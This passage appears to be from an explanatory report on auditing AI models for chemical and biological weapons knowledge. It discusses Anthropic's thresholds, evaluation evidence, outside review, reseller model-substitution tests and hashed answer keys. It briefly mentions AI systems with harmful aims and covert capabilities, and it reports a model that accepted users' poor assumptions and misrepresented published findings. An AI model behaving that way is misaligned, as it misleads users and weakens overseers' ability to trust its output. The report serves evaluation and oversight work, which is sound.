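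A knowledge test can serve as one of these tasks. If a model knew almost no virology and had no way to look it up, it could hardly advise a virologist. Leading models now outscore experts on virology tests, so their scores can no longer support this argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a fully structured argument about a different danger, AI systems with harmful aims of their own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the argument into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough possible threats, which is the claim most vulnerable to availability bias.

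### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known kinds of these weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind.

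Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model explains the second judgement largely by comparison. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, and it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The more detailed evidence is in the system card for Mythos 5.1, where Anthropic reports these results:

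| Evidence on Mythos 5.1 | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test, with pictures | 0.58 | Experts average 0.221 |
| Designing and predicting RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | 57 people from the top of the US job market in the field |
| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's |

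Knowledge tests contributed mainly to the CB-1 decision. Anthropic concluded from the virology results and other evidence that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed this lower threshold. It also relied on the model being generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already treated as CB-1. This is a sensible use of a high score, because if the conclusion is wrong, the only result is unnecessary safeguards.

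The scores were too imprecise to be used for much more. When Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, the order of two earlier models reversed. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't regard such differences as meaningful.

For CB-2, Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient", and Mythos 5.1 did well on them. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that the model remained below the threshold on the findings of people who had worked with it. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted users' poor assumptions, gave over-optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings. A list of the facts the model knows would reveal almost none of these weaknesses of judgement.

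Some of the human evidence pointed the other way. In one exercise, five biologists worked with specialists in language models to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organiser that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this case. The exercise was small and dealt with a defensive problem, but replacing scarce expertise is close to the definition of CB-2.

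Most participants used an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses, which were the main evidence of inability, were somewhat worse in this version than in the final model. It says the final model has similar weaknesses, but that the difference modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

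An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The reviewers note that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations, and that only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of the three rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. The reviewers estimate that human participants in the RNA test had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, so the model may have been capable of more. For this estimate, they compared the price of computing with scientists' pay, which is only a rough guide to whether extra computing would have raised the score.

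### Whether the method would detect a step change

Anthropic was already less confident before these decisions. In June 2026, it wrote that placing Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The definition of the threshold had recently changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, reports that the older wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer wording concerns whether the model could replace world-leading specialists through the whole process. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but "has not crossed CB-2" is still a claim about one version of the policy, and a certificate would have to specify which version.

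In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quotes results that show a moderate improvement. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found frequent lapses of judgement.

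Mowshowitz objects to the method. He expects someone will one day find a way around the models' characteristic failures, which would suddenly increase what people can do with them. He isn't convinced Anthropic's approach would detect this in advance, and he asks what higher result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

His doubt is well founded, because the approach infers inability from failures that testers observed over a limited period. If a new way of using the model fixed its poor judgement, its abilities could rise without retraining, because it already has the knowledge. Knowledge tests wouldn't detect the change, since they measure only the knowledge, which was already strong. Choosing in advance which result would be cause for concern would at least stop a developer from adjusting the standard after seeing the data.

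*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests, as a partial remedy, keeping the two thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. It notes that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 without declaring that the model had crossed CB-2, so important decisions are already made between the thresholds. With warning levels, auditors could report partial progress, though they would still need to identify the right bottlenecks.

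Anthropic relied on safeguards for the public Fable models rather than claiming that the models lacked dangerous knowledge. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. A certificate for such a product would have to cover how well the block works, because the underlying model may hold the knowledge.

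### What outside evaluators can see

An auditor with better access can support stronger claims. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, not its knowledge of biology. METR had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API, with the model's written reasoning visible. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

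METR's evaluations also show the limits of such arrangements. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted its public summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. For its broader view of AI research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a later report based on much more internal information.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested Opus 5.5. Frontier Design also ran the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, but running one exercise is not the same as assessing the whole argument. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision found no published sign of an independent assessment for chemical and biological risks. They recommend giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data behind the decision and the chance to ask follow-up questions.

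The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for something close to the evidence an auditor would need for a claim about what people with stated resources could get a model to do. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, published in 2025, commits them to methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it during testing. Developers must be at least as able as the relevant attackers to draw out what the model can do.

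The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. It allows exceptions if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have both the expertise and permission to see the material.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, relies on agreements with developers for access to models before release. None of these arrangements calls for anyone to certify that a model doesn't know the facts on a given list.

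### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

A certificate applies to the system the auditor tested, and developers often have several versions of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An inventory made through Fable could therefore miss knowledge that an approved user could get from Mythos.

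Safeguards also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still blocking dual-use work such as virology. The change reduced false alarms for legitimate users but made results from the original version out of date.

Smaller changes can go unannounced. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests of models on the same biology prompts. Most results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. An auditor relying on the model's answers would have recorded many more gaps in its knowledge in October than in November.

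A company that resells access to a model could also save money by secretly passing customers' requests to a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that identifies a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. Most models give the same answers to easy questions, and a single model's answers to very obscure ones vary, so the test uses questions in between, which one model answers consistently and others often answer differently. For example, if a model always says that a minor bridge opened in 1874 when it opened in 1881, that mistake helps to identify it.

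The test has four steps:

1. The auditor asks the official service for facts with numerical answers, such as dates, and keeps those that it answers the same way under different settings.
2. The auditor asks the official service again and calculates a cautious upper limit, *p₀*, on how often it departs from its earlier answers.
3. The auditor asks the reseller's service the same questions, and counts *k* disagreements among *n* valid answers.
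4. The auditor calculates the chance of at least *k* disagreements if the true rate were *p₀*:

P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀)

If this chance is below 5%, the auditor reports that the services differ. Suppose the limit is 15% and the reseller's service gives 100 valid answers. About 15 disagreements would be unremarkable, but the auditor would report a difference if there were 22 or more.

Fang and colleagues tested their method on 16 commercial services. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. In a simulation, a version of the test caught 95% of cases in which a reseller diverted 15% of requests. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the auditor had prepared the questions. Of the 28 services the researchers checked on six real reseller platforms,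 seven were inconsistent with the models they advertised.

These results make the method practical for checking a reseller, but it covers only part of what a certificate would need. It compares the reseller with the developer's official service, and doesn't show that the official service runs the model that an auditor examined before release. To check that, an auditor could record a fingerprint during the audit and repeat the test later. Even then, the test might miss a weakened safeguard, because Fang and colleagues designed it to tolerate changes in hidden instructions and settings. A reseller that recognised the questions could also send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

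### Keeping the list safe

A distillery can't have a model checked for its secret recipe without trusting someone with the recipe. Checking a model for hazardous knowledge also means trusting someone with that knowledge, and the finished inventory is more dangerous than the list the checker started with. It would collect scattered information in one place, confirm which parts are correct and show which model supplies them.

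The simplest protection is to limit who can see the material, as WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test have done. This also keeps the questions out of training data, but fewer people can then check the questions, the marking or the conclusions.

Another published approach is to hash the answer key. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody has a practical way to calculate the text from the string. The distillery could publish the question "How many grams of saffron go into each barrel?" with only the hash of the right answer. The auditor's software would hash the model's answer and compare the two strings. A match would show the model was right, without the distillery revealing the recipe beforehand.

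Hashing works poorly for answers that are easy to guess. If the answer is a whole number up to 1,000, anyone can hash every possibility and find the match. Even with a deliberately slow hash function that takes one second per attempt, the search would take less than 17 minutes. With a trillion equally likely possibilities, it would take one computer more than 30,000 years. Short factual answers are easy to mark, but they often have few enough possibilities to search. The wording must also match exactly, because "12 grams" and "twelve grams" produce unrelated hashes.

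Hashing protects the answer key but not the test results. When the model gets an answer right, whoever runs the test learns that it is right, so the test records need as much protection as the original list.

Hashes can also make a certificate harder to manipulate. Before testing, an auditor could combine the full list with a long random number and publish the hash of the result. An authorised reviewer who later received the list and the number could confirm that the auditor hadn't dropped items that the model turned out to know. The random number would prevent outsiders from testing guesses about the list. The statement "this procedure found no item from this list" would then refer to a fixed list that the public never sees.

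Even a certificate that contains no hazardous facts can reveal too much. An attacker who reads that one model knows 14 of 20 listed items, while its competitors know two or three, learns which model to question. The auditor could give the details to the developer and the regulator, and publish only the general conclusion. The public would then have to trust that conclusion without seeing the details, which makes the auditor's independence more important.
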